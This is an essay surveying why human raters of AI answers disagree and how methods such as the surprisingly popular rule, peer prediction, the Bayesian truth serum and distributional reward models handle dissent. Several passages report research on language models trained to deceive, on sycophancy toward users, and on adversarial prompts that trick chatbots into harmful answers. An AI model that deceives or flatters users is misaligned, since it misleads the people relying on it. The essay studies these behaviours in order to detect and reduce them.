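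*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a collection of harm ratings, includes a prompt that divided people. It asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Suppose two raters must say whether answering it would be harmful. Each could split the verdict into a forecast of how many of every 100,000 people who ask will be injured because of the answer, and a limit on how many injuries would be acceptable given the answer's value to students, nurses and worried parents.

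| | Forecast | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 3 | harmful |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | not harmful |

If rater A adopted B's forecast, A would call the answer harmless, because 1 is below A's limit of 3. If B adopted A's forecast, B would call it harmful. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from their forecasts. A would tolerate more risk than B, although A seems more cautious from the verdicts alone.

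Splitting the question may also change the answers. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four simple rules, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content. For each of 2,000 pictures or comments per rule, 20 people said whether the features were present, and another 20 saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Any one feature broke the rule, so the two groups' answers should have led to the same verdicts. On average, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and by about 20 points for meals and dogs. People were generally more likely to report a banned feature than a broken rule, and the difference remained when the researchers told the first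 group what setting the judgments were for.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people don't judge violations by finding facts and then applying a rule. The study's "factual" features involved standards too, such as how big a dog must be to count as large. Someone who knows that the rule bans large dogs may set that standard higher. So a developer who adds a factual question to a rating form can't assume that the answer is the factual part of the rater's overall verdict.

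### Three psychiatrists

When people who know a subject well still disagree, the reason may not be their values alone. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) roughly concludes that only values divided the experts it studied. After spending 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences, three board-certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales for qualities such as correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm.

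Their agreement was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and random error, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The lowest figure was for whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this scale. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, the stricter one explained that they gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI system and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

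Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical frameworks. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The researchers doubt that more training would make the psychiatrists agree, because they had already practised with the scales and each applied a coherent approach.

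This explanation is convincing for the scale about an AI system's limits. The psychiatrists could easily have agreed on whether an answer contained a reminder, but they disagreed about whether it needed one. Other parts of the frameworks are predictions. The psychiatrist who cared most about seeking help said that a cold answer makes people close the chat and not try again, which researchers could test. Another said that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk. Experts who can't foresee the consequences of an answer may disagree about them for years even if they share values. Jafari and colleagues call the conflict irreducible, but nobody showed the psychiatrists evidence about what happened to users and asked them to rate the answers again.

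The form had separate scales for the severity and the likelihood of the potential harm. But the ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists seem to have used both to record much the same overall impression of risk.

The study is also limited in that all three psychiatrists trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so the ratings don't show how much one person's judgments vary from day to day. The abstract says that answers about suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but in the paper's figures, disagreement was very slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

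### Facts that nobody on the panel has

A much larger set of expert ratings points to another cause of disagreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Few were consistently strict or lenient, and differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments.

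Physicians had separately recorded the kind of uncertainty in some of the prompts. Raters disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context. When the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty.

One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues suggested that missing context matters because raters have to imagine the person who will receive the answer, and may imagine different people. The resulting disagreement is factual, because it would end if the prompt gave the patient's age or history. But no minority on the panel is better informed, since none of the raters knows the missing detail.

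Missing context explains only a small part of the disagreement. The labels for uncertainty accounted for about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained. In 94% of the cases there were exactly two raters, so when they disagreed, neither was in the majority.

Borgohain and Mariathas also had three AI models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. One model classified 91% of the criteria as normative and another 71%, and the three agreed only moderately. A developer who wants to use the surprisingly popular rule only on factual questions would first have to sort the questions in this way.

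### Harm, offence and hatred

Panels of two or three raters can't show much about a minority. Li and colleagues had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as a connection with crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits.

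These small percentages don't mean that people mostly agreed. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and the unexplained variation may include random error and personal differences that the questionnaires missed.

People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. The first result has at least two plausible explanations. Someone who has suffered online abuse may know better what a request is likely to lead to, or may be less willing to tolerate the same risk. Because each person gave only one number per prompt, the data fit both explanations.

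*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal. For 405 (42.6%) of 950 test posts on which raters disagreed, every rater chose either "hateful" or "offensive". The researchers suggest that people draw the line between the two in different places.

Their best evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. On these posts, raters who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for raters who chose the same label, so careless reading probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements. But two people can highlight the same word and know different things about it. One may know that members of the group in question use it for themselves,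 or that it has become code for something worse.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise. A rater who misreads a post can produce the same two-to-one split as a rater who has a different standard. The data therefore don't fully support the title's reference to "minority values."

### Questions with two right answers

Some questions have more than one correct answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Two raters can know all of this and still choose different years because they read the question differently. A rater from Sabah might also prefer 1963 because it gives Sabah a place in the country's founding.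 The raters would then differ in values, even though the question looks purely factual.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates sources of disagreement in the material and the task from those in the raters. Disagreement over the independence question comes mainly from the material and the task, and an answer that gave both dates might satisfy everyone.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could mark any number of the answers as acceptable. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. For these prompts, a developer who kept only the most popular answer would have discarded another that most raters accepted.

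Three raters per prompt provide only limited support for this result. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the observed 79%. The observed figure therefore mainly shows that people accept most answers when the form allows it, and isn't evidence of groups with different views. Under a stricter test, only 21.5% of prompts had more than one answer that all three raters accepted.

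Participants in the study accepted more than one answer to the same prompt in 70% of cases. A forced choice could have put people who were content with either answer on opposite sides, creating a minority with no real objection to the majority's choice.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Other raters may have no view to record. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who rated the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and an AI system's ordinary greeting in reply, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them (57%) the rater had no real preference. Because they had selected these cases for inconsistency, the 57% doesn't show how many ratings in general reflect no real preference.

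They also compared people's scores for seven pairs of similar prompts in Li and colleagues' data. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help making a nuclear reactor dangerous, and 0 to a reworded version. About 12% of the comparisons were strongly inconsistent, meaning that a rater scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart or clearly ranked unequal prompts in the wrong order.

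For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They may have noticed dangers that the others missed, but a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters can therefore change which side is in the minority, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters know more.

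### When most raters are wrong

Treating every disagreement as legitimate would also be a mistake, because raters often reward answers for qualities that have little to do with accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared AI answers written with different degrees of assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and an assertive tone also distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. Overall preference scores underweighted factual accuracy.

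*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures this more directly. The researchers planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one answer from each pair of long factual answers, and three raters compared the two. Excluding ties, the raters chose the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would still prefer the less accurate answer in about 14% of pairs. The figure would be higher if raters tended to miss the same errors.

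Citations can mislead people in a similar way. On the website Search Arena, users compare answers from AI systems that search the web. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that irrelevant citations helped an answer win almost as much as citations that supported its claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Presumably few users would want irrelevant citations if they checked them, so the judgments of a minority who did check would deserve more weight.

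Users of a similar website for questions about scientific literature were more discriminating. *SciArena* (2025) found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a later analysis of votes from the same site, found that people slightly preferred answers with more varied citations but fewer of them overall. The size of the problem therefore depends on who is voting and what they are asking about.

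Reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, are sometimes wrong when the raters are right. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most human judges preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models favoured a vague one. The judges in that part of the study were the researchers themselves, who may have been more alert to vagueness than ordinary raters.

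A choice that goes against written principles may not be a mistake. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared human choices in two safety datasets with 21 principles, using GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. Where at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, people still chose the unfavoured answer in 28.9% of pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in the second. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Many may be mistakes, but some raters may have applied a reasonable standard that wasn't on the list, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some answers.

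Style preferences are just as hard to classify. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 French votes on AI answers, cautions that such votes measure what people prefer, not what is accurate. It also mentions an earlier study of style that couldn't determine whether people's preferences reflected bias or real quality. One rater may choose an answer with headings and lists because it is easier to use, and another because it looks more reliable. Learning that the answer contains a serious error might change the second rater's vote but not the first rater's taste for headings.

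## Have these mechanisms been tried on AI systems and their feedback?

Researchers have trained language models with peer prediction and with the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), and have used the surprisingly popular (SP) rule to combine models' answers. Work on human raters is less advanced, and a limited search found no dataset in which people both compared AI answers and predicted how other raters would choose. Such data would allow the most direct test of vote predictions in AI feedback. Researchers could compare facts with tastes, as suggested earlier for the art study, by using some pairs in which one answer contains an error and others that differ only in tone.

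### Human raters who predict other people's judgments

The closest data are in *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The study used 120 online comments that members of a group, such as women, had judged for toxicity, with at least 50 judgments per comment. Other people estimated what percentage of that group would find each comment toxic, and their estimates were generally too low.

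A researcher could apply the SP rule to these data even though the voters and predictors were different people. But the predictors generally underestimated offence, which would push the rule toward "toxic" even for some comments that most of the group found acceptable. Those results would reflect the general underestimation rather than hidden knowledge about a particular comment.

Language models made these estimates more accurately than individual people did. A single model's estimate was about as close to the group's true share as the average of three to five members' own judgments. A developer might therefore want a model to supply the predictions, but the SP rule relies on predictions that err in the right direction. If a model predicted every vote share perfectly, no answer would get more votes than predicted, so none would be surprisingly popular.

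*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) asked raters what offended them and what they thought would offend people with different politics. It notes a link to BTS, but the raters judged whether a post would offend the other group, not how many people would agree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied comparisons of AI answers and used mouse tracking to record how people read them. Raters reread an answer in about half of the trials, and agreement was higher in those trials. This suggests researchers can collect more than a vote from each rater, though reading patterns don't reveal what a rater expects others to choose.

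Other recent work concerns paying people who compare AI answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies how to assess and motivate these raters, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes test items for the same purpose. Both model an ideal rater's vote as a random draw from the population's preferences, which does not separately represent a rater who dissents because of better information.

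Peer prediction has also backfired with paid online workers. The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which workers could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and people with no incentive to be truthful reported more honestly than they did. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the payments had little room to improve the reports. Payments might help more when people compare two long AI answers, which does take effort.

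### When language models vote

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the SP rule on five open-weight models. They asked each model the same yes-or-no questions 25 times, and asked it what percentage of language models would answer yes. The questions covered general facts, common sense, forecasts and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Neither the SP rule nor any of four other ways of combining the votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On the forecasts, every method did about as well as guessing.

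On the expert problems, choosing the opposite of the SP rule's answer was right 80% of the time, so the rule itself was right only about 20% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. There were only 35 of these problems, and the exam's creators had discarded questions that leading models could answer. With yes-or-no questions, that leaves many on which models favour the wrong answer, so most rules based on their votes will do badly. (An appendix says that the SP rule produced large gains on these problems, but the biggest gain over a majority vote for any single model was about five percentage points.)

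Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the general failure to shared errors. When several models got the same problem wrong in a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models tended to pick the same letter even when shown a random string of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D. The models were also much better at predicting one another's votes than at judging whether an answer was right. Accurate vote predictions don't help the SP rule if none of the models can identify the right answer.

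In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often one model gives a particular answer when another does, across thousands of questions, and used those rates as the predictions instead of asking the models for them. They prove that if the models' errors are independent and no model does worse than guessing, the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the SP rule.

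Their example has two models that are always right and two that guess between two answers. A quarter of the time, both guessers pick the wrong answer and the vote is tied. The SP rule then picks the wrong answer because the guessers' agreement is more surprising: they agree only half the time, while the reliable models always agree.

The experimental results were more mixed. Ai and colleagues tested the SP rule on 16 teams of four models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the rule was less accurate than a majority vote for all 16 teams, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. On UltraFeedback, which contains pairs of AI answers with the preferred one marked, it was more accurate for 15 of the 16 teams, and about 1.5 points better on average.

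The second result is encouraging because it comes from preference data, but it probably doesn't show the rule choosing an informed minority's answer over the majority's. With four models, two answers and no bias toward the first or second position, this version of the rule cannot overturn a three-to-one majority. It can only break two-to-two ties, which the majority vote settled at random. Some of the models favoured one position, and the rule may have done better partly because it corrected for that bias.

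UltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI judge, GPT-4, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that judge. If two answers differ only in tone, a model that ranks them differently from GPT-4 counts as wrong. Better results on this dataset therefore don't show that a method handles value-laden prompts well.

Ai and colleagues also gave more weight to models that seemed more accurate, judging by how the models' answers matched one another. With the four strongest models, this raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 72.2% to 73.7%. It helped more on MMLU questions where at least two of the four had chosen the same wrong option, but accuracy there rose only from 17% to 25%.

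Plain agreement can work well when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from 12 candidate answers by one strong model. On reasoning tests, this beat the other methods without access to the answer key. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it did as well as choosing with the key. These problems had correct answers, and the method used no vote predictions.

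### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several models answer the same question. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, the target is another of these models, and the expert is a separate, often much weaker model.

The expert first estimates how likely the target's answer is from the question alone. It then reads the source's answer and estimates again. The source's score is

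log (probability after reading the source / probability before).

If the probability rises from 10% to 30%, the source scores log 3, or 1.10. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the source scores −0.69. Answers of several hundred words have tiny probabilities, but the score is still the log of the ratio between them. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's final score is its average score as a source.

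A well-informed answer should help predict a poorly informed one more than the reverse, as Prelec remarked about experts and non-experts. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models share a prior, honest answering is a stable pattern that earns at least as much reward as any other. This approximately holds even if their priors differ, provided the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough.

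They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to favour answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings of the answers by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

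Weak experts also did well at detecting deception. A model's direct ratings of answers were worse than guesses when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one depends on what it reads. This would mean that a misleading source damages a weak expert's predictions more and so gets a lower score.

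The same dependence on weak experts appears when the aim is to identify correct answers. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with correctness for models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
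| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The method's most relevant failure for minorities came in tests on groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, some of which were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when they made up at least half the group. This included the case with three deceptive copies, where the honest copy was an informed minority. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, and were mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive.

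A program could check the answers to all the questions, so the experiments don't cover values. On the biopsy question, a gentle answer among mostly blunt ones would probably help the expert less in predicting the others. It would then get a low score, and training on such scores would make the model blunter.

### The Bayesian truth serum as a training reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses BTS to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The population is 64 responses from one model to the same prompt, which contains a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. Each response includes an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would answer "true". The BTS formula scores all 64 responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

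Suppose 40 of the 64 responses side with the user, and all 64 predict that 75% will. Siding with the user scores log(0.625/0.75), or −0.18, and disagreeing scores log(0.375/0.25), or +0.41. Every response gets the same prediction score, so training favours disagreement. If all 64 side with the user and predict this with full confidence, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

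The main experiment used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with 800 questions for training and 100 for testing. Adding the user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by two percentage points.

Training on the correct answers gave a similar result, with 5% of answers changing. An established method that trains on invented user opinions paired with correct answers did slightly better, with 1% changing, and used about one-eightieth as much computing power. The BTS reward is therefore most useful when nobody has labelled the answers.

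It isn't clear that rewarding surprisingly common answers caused the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions reduced the share of changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this reduction, because the prediction score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer to nearly everything. The peer truth serum, which needs no predictions, reduced the share of changed answers by 15 points.

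The effect was also less consistent on other models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models showed no significant fall in sycophancy on the true-or-false test. Phi-3 improved significantly only under the prompt that asked for predictions, and the researchers had chosen that version of the model by hand after looking at its accuracy. They trained each model once per setup, so we can't tell how much chance affected the results.

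The theory has limits too. One theorem shows that, in a large enough group, an honest response earns more on average than one that follows the user. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove training will make the model less sycophantic. Another theorem shows that no strategy shared by all the responses earns a higher average answer score than honesty. But always giving the opposite of what the model believes earns the same score, because reversing every answer and prediction leaves all the scores unchanged. The method therefore relies on the model being mostly honest at the start.

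As with people, the serum rewards a model for answering sincerely, even if the answer is wrong. If the model believes honey is safe for infants, the reward encourages it to keep saying so when a well-informed parent objects.

### What a minority of samples represents

Two other tests by Mytsyk and colleagues are more closely related to values. In one, a user argues against the model's position over five turns. In the other, the user asks five questions built around a stereotype. Across these tests and one about false premises, SmolLM3 resisted the user for an average of 0.79 more turns after training. But a model can get a perfect score on the first test by repeating its opening answer, and on the second by always answering "false". The results show that the model became more resistant to pressure, but not that it had considered the values involved or that its position matched anyone else's.

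The wording of the prediction question could cause trouble on value-laden prompts. The model predicts what people would say, but the formula compares this prediction with the model's own responses. Suppose the model judges a risky request acceptable in 60% of its responses, and in all of them predicts that 45% of people would agree that it is acceptable. "Acceptable" then scores +0.29 and "unacceptable" −0.32, so training makes the model more permissive because its answers already differ from its own estimate of human opinion. The prediction score should narrow this gap over time by rewarding predictions that match the responses, but the answers may have shifted by then.

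Treating samples as a population also has a more basic problem. The 64 responses come from the same model and the same prompt, and differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. If 20 disagree with the other 44, those 20 don't rest on any information that the rest lack. They may still be right, since one line of reasoning can avoid a mistake that appears in another. But if 20 responses pick the gentle biopsy answer, they don't represent 20 people who prefer it, or necessarily any fixed share of raters.

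Making the samples more varied doesn't necessarily help. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues increased the randomness of the models' answers, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Combining different models makes the votes somewhat more independent, but probably less than the number of votes would suggest, because the models share errors.

Language models may be more useful for estimating how common a view is among people, as in the study of toxic comments. But Amin and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering could make its estimates worse, because it shifted toward applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. They also recommend relying on people rather than models when a group is very specific or underrepresented, as many value minorities are likely to be.

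## What should be done with a minority that cannot be classified?

None of the methods described so far can reliably show why 30 raters out of 100 dissent, but the developer has to train the system on something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three responses: remove the dissent as noise, personalise the answers, or ask for more information. They prove that anonymous choices between two answers can't show which of the three is right. An even split, for example, could come from raters who are all guessing, from two camps with fixed preferences, or from raters who have no preference but had to choose. When two situations produce the same votes, any test that uses only the votes must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

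Saravanan and colleagues recommend asking some raters twice, to measure how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting some abstain, to measure how many have no preference. If many abstain, the developer should ask for more information. If few abstain, the developer should personalise when much of the disagreement is stable and otherwise treat the dissent as noise. This worked on synthetic data, but they acknowledge that stable disagreement need not reflect values. If all 100 raters on the honey question answered consistently and none abstained, a developer following this rule would personalise, and parents who like the reassuring answer would receive it.

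### Comparing the costs of being wrong

A developer who can't classify a minority can still compare what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the minority is right about a fact that the majority has wrong. Each possible action then has an

expected loss = p × (loss if the minority is right) + (1 − p) × (loss if it isn't),

and the developer picks the action with the lowest figure. All the numbers in the next two examples are illustrative.

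In the honey question, suppose the developer has never heard of infant botulism and gives the 30 dissenters only a 20% chance of being right. If they are right, telling parents that honey is safe carries a loss of 1,000 units, because a baby could become seriously ill. If they are wrong, telling parents to wait carries a loss of 5 units, because some babies miss a harmless food for a few months. Looking up the official advice carries a loss of 2 units.

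| Action | Loss if the minority is right | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the minority's answer | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Keep the majority's answer | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Present both as reasonable | 300 | 2 | 61.6 |
| Check, then give the correct answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The developer should look it up. If that isn't possible, the warning is next best, even though the developer thinks it is probably unnecessary. The warning is better than the reassuring answer whenever p is above about 0.5%, so a rough estimate of p is enough.

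A less reliable check could be useless. Suppose it misses a real danger 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a reassuring result, the chance that the minority is right would still be about 1.2%. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so the developer should give the warning whatever the check finds.

Now suppose 70 raters want a recipe as a numbered list and 30 want it in paragraphs. There is a 2% chance that the 30 know something relevant, for example, that many users have recipes read aloud by software that garbles lists. Otherwise the two groups differ only in taste.

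| Action | Loss if the minority is right on a fact | Loss if it is only taste | Expected loss (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use paragraphs | 0 | 7 | 6.86 |
| Always use lists | 10 | 3 | 3.14 |
| Let each user choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check, then act on the result | 2 | 3 | 2.98 |

Here the developer should preserve both and skip the check, which would add a loss of 2 and reduce the other losses by only 0.02 on average. For a question such as whether something is "too risky", the minority could be right about the facts, wrong about them, or more cautious than the majority, so the developer needs a probability and a loss for each case.

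A starting estimate of p, the probability that the minority is right, could come from checking a random sample of past disputes on the same subject and counting how often the smaller group had the facts right. This would be better than using the minority's size, since 30 dissenters out of 100 don't necessarily have a 30% chance of being right.

A developer can't work out the losses from the votes either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit from seeing this information and 20% each gain 50. The average gain is 9.2 units per user, but the vote is 80 to 20 against. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only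 people's choices between answers can always rank answers by their average benefit. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking groups how much they stand to lose gives each a reason to exaggerate.

### Asking about accuracy and preference separately

A rating form can include separate questions about whether an answer's claims are correct and which answer the rater would rather receive. Researchers should then check the claims when raters disagree about correctness, and keep both answers when raters disagree only about which they prefer.

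Raters still disagree about facts when asked about them separately. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset in which several people rated the same AI answers from 0 to 4 on different qualities. Raters differed by at least two points on helpfulness for 43.5% of answers and on correctness for 42.0%. Wang and colleagues say disagreement is more pronounced on subjective qualities, but these two figures are nearly equal. Some raters may not have known the facts. Others may have let their overall impression decide both scores, as the three psychiatrists seem to have done with severity and likelihood of harm.

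A short written reason would help separate these explanations. Chua and colleagues asked for one with every judgment, and Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend the practice. In their example, an evaluator sees a privacy risk in an AI answer because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her vote alone would look like an odd opinion, but the developer can check her reason. The developer could also check "Honey can carry botulism spores", but no check could refute "I would want to hear it gently". Raters can also give a factual reason for a preference they would hold anyway, so a false reason doesn't prove that the preference depended on it.

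### Sending factual disputes to experts

Checking every answer would be expensive, so developers usually send only some of them to experts. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how AI models moderate images with text, had two models each judge every case twice. Experts reviewed every case in which the four judgments split 3–1 or 2–2, then confirmed, revised or removed it. Unanimous cases became candidates for an audit.

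People who know about botulism are a minority, so a small panel may include none of them and may unanimously choose the wrong answer. A developer who follows the expected-loss rule would therefore also audit unanimous answers on subjects where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

Experts can protect an informed minority, but they can also have their own values recorded as the correct answer. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online shops that sends uncertain cases, limited to under 20% of the total, to human reviewers. The system's reported accuracy counts every case that reached a reviewer as correct. That may be reasonable for a shop that sets its own labelling rules. But suppose a developer asks three doctors whether an answer about coming off a prescribed medicine is "too risky" and records their verdict as verified. The label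 now includes the doctors' tolerance for risk, and a patient who would accept a 2% chance of harm appears to be mistaken. The developer should instead ask the doctors how often people come to harm, how sure they are and what evidence they have.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

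P(A > B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A wide spread indicates that something missing from the data affects the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this "hidden context", and it can include a rater's values, information that only the rater has, or plain irrationality. The spread therefore doesn't show which kind of minority is responsible.

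They tested the idea on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone, and only 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

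A developer can use the distribution cautiously by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One of the distributional models preferred it 32% of the time when the researchers used its average scores, but only 13% when they used the 1st percentile of each distribution.

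On the honey question, this would protect the informed minority if the 30 raters gave the reassuring answer very low scores. But if 10% of raters wrongly believed that a recommended vaccine was dangerous, the same caution would count against the correct answer.

The spread is also hard to measure from comparisons alone. A 70% preference fits both an average gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 and an average gap of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels for the quality of each answer.

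Wang and colleagues' newer model can represent several separate clusters of scores for one answer. It produced separate clusters of correctness scores for 62% of answers that received both low and high ratings from people, and for 38% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other. It can therefore preserve a split between people who know a fact and people who don't. Its uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to check. Setting aside the 30% of decisions the model was least certain about raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five tests with objectively correct answers.

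Other methods keep several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set in which the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. With ten models, seven would favour the reassuring honey answer. *PAFO* (2026) trains a model on everyone's ratings, which tends to follow the majority, and then trains a copy of it on a minority's ratings. PAFO suits the biopsy question, since each patient could get the tone they prefer. But on the honey question, parents similar to the raters who already know about botulism would get the warning, while the parents who need it would get the reassurance.

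### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgments count. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. The developer describes a jury, such as six men and six women with certain backgrounds, and the system draws 100 juries that fit the description and combines their predicted verdicts.

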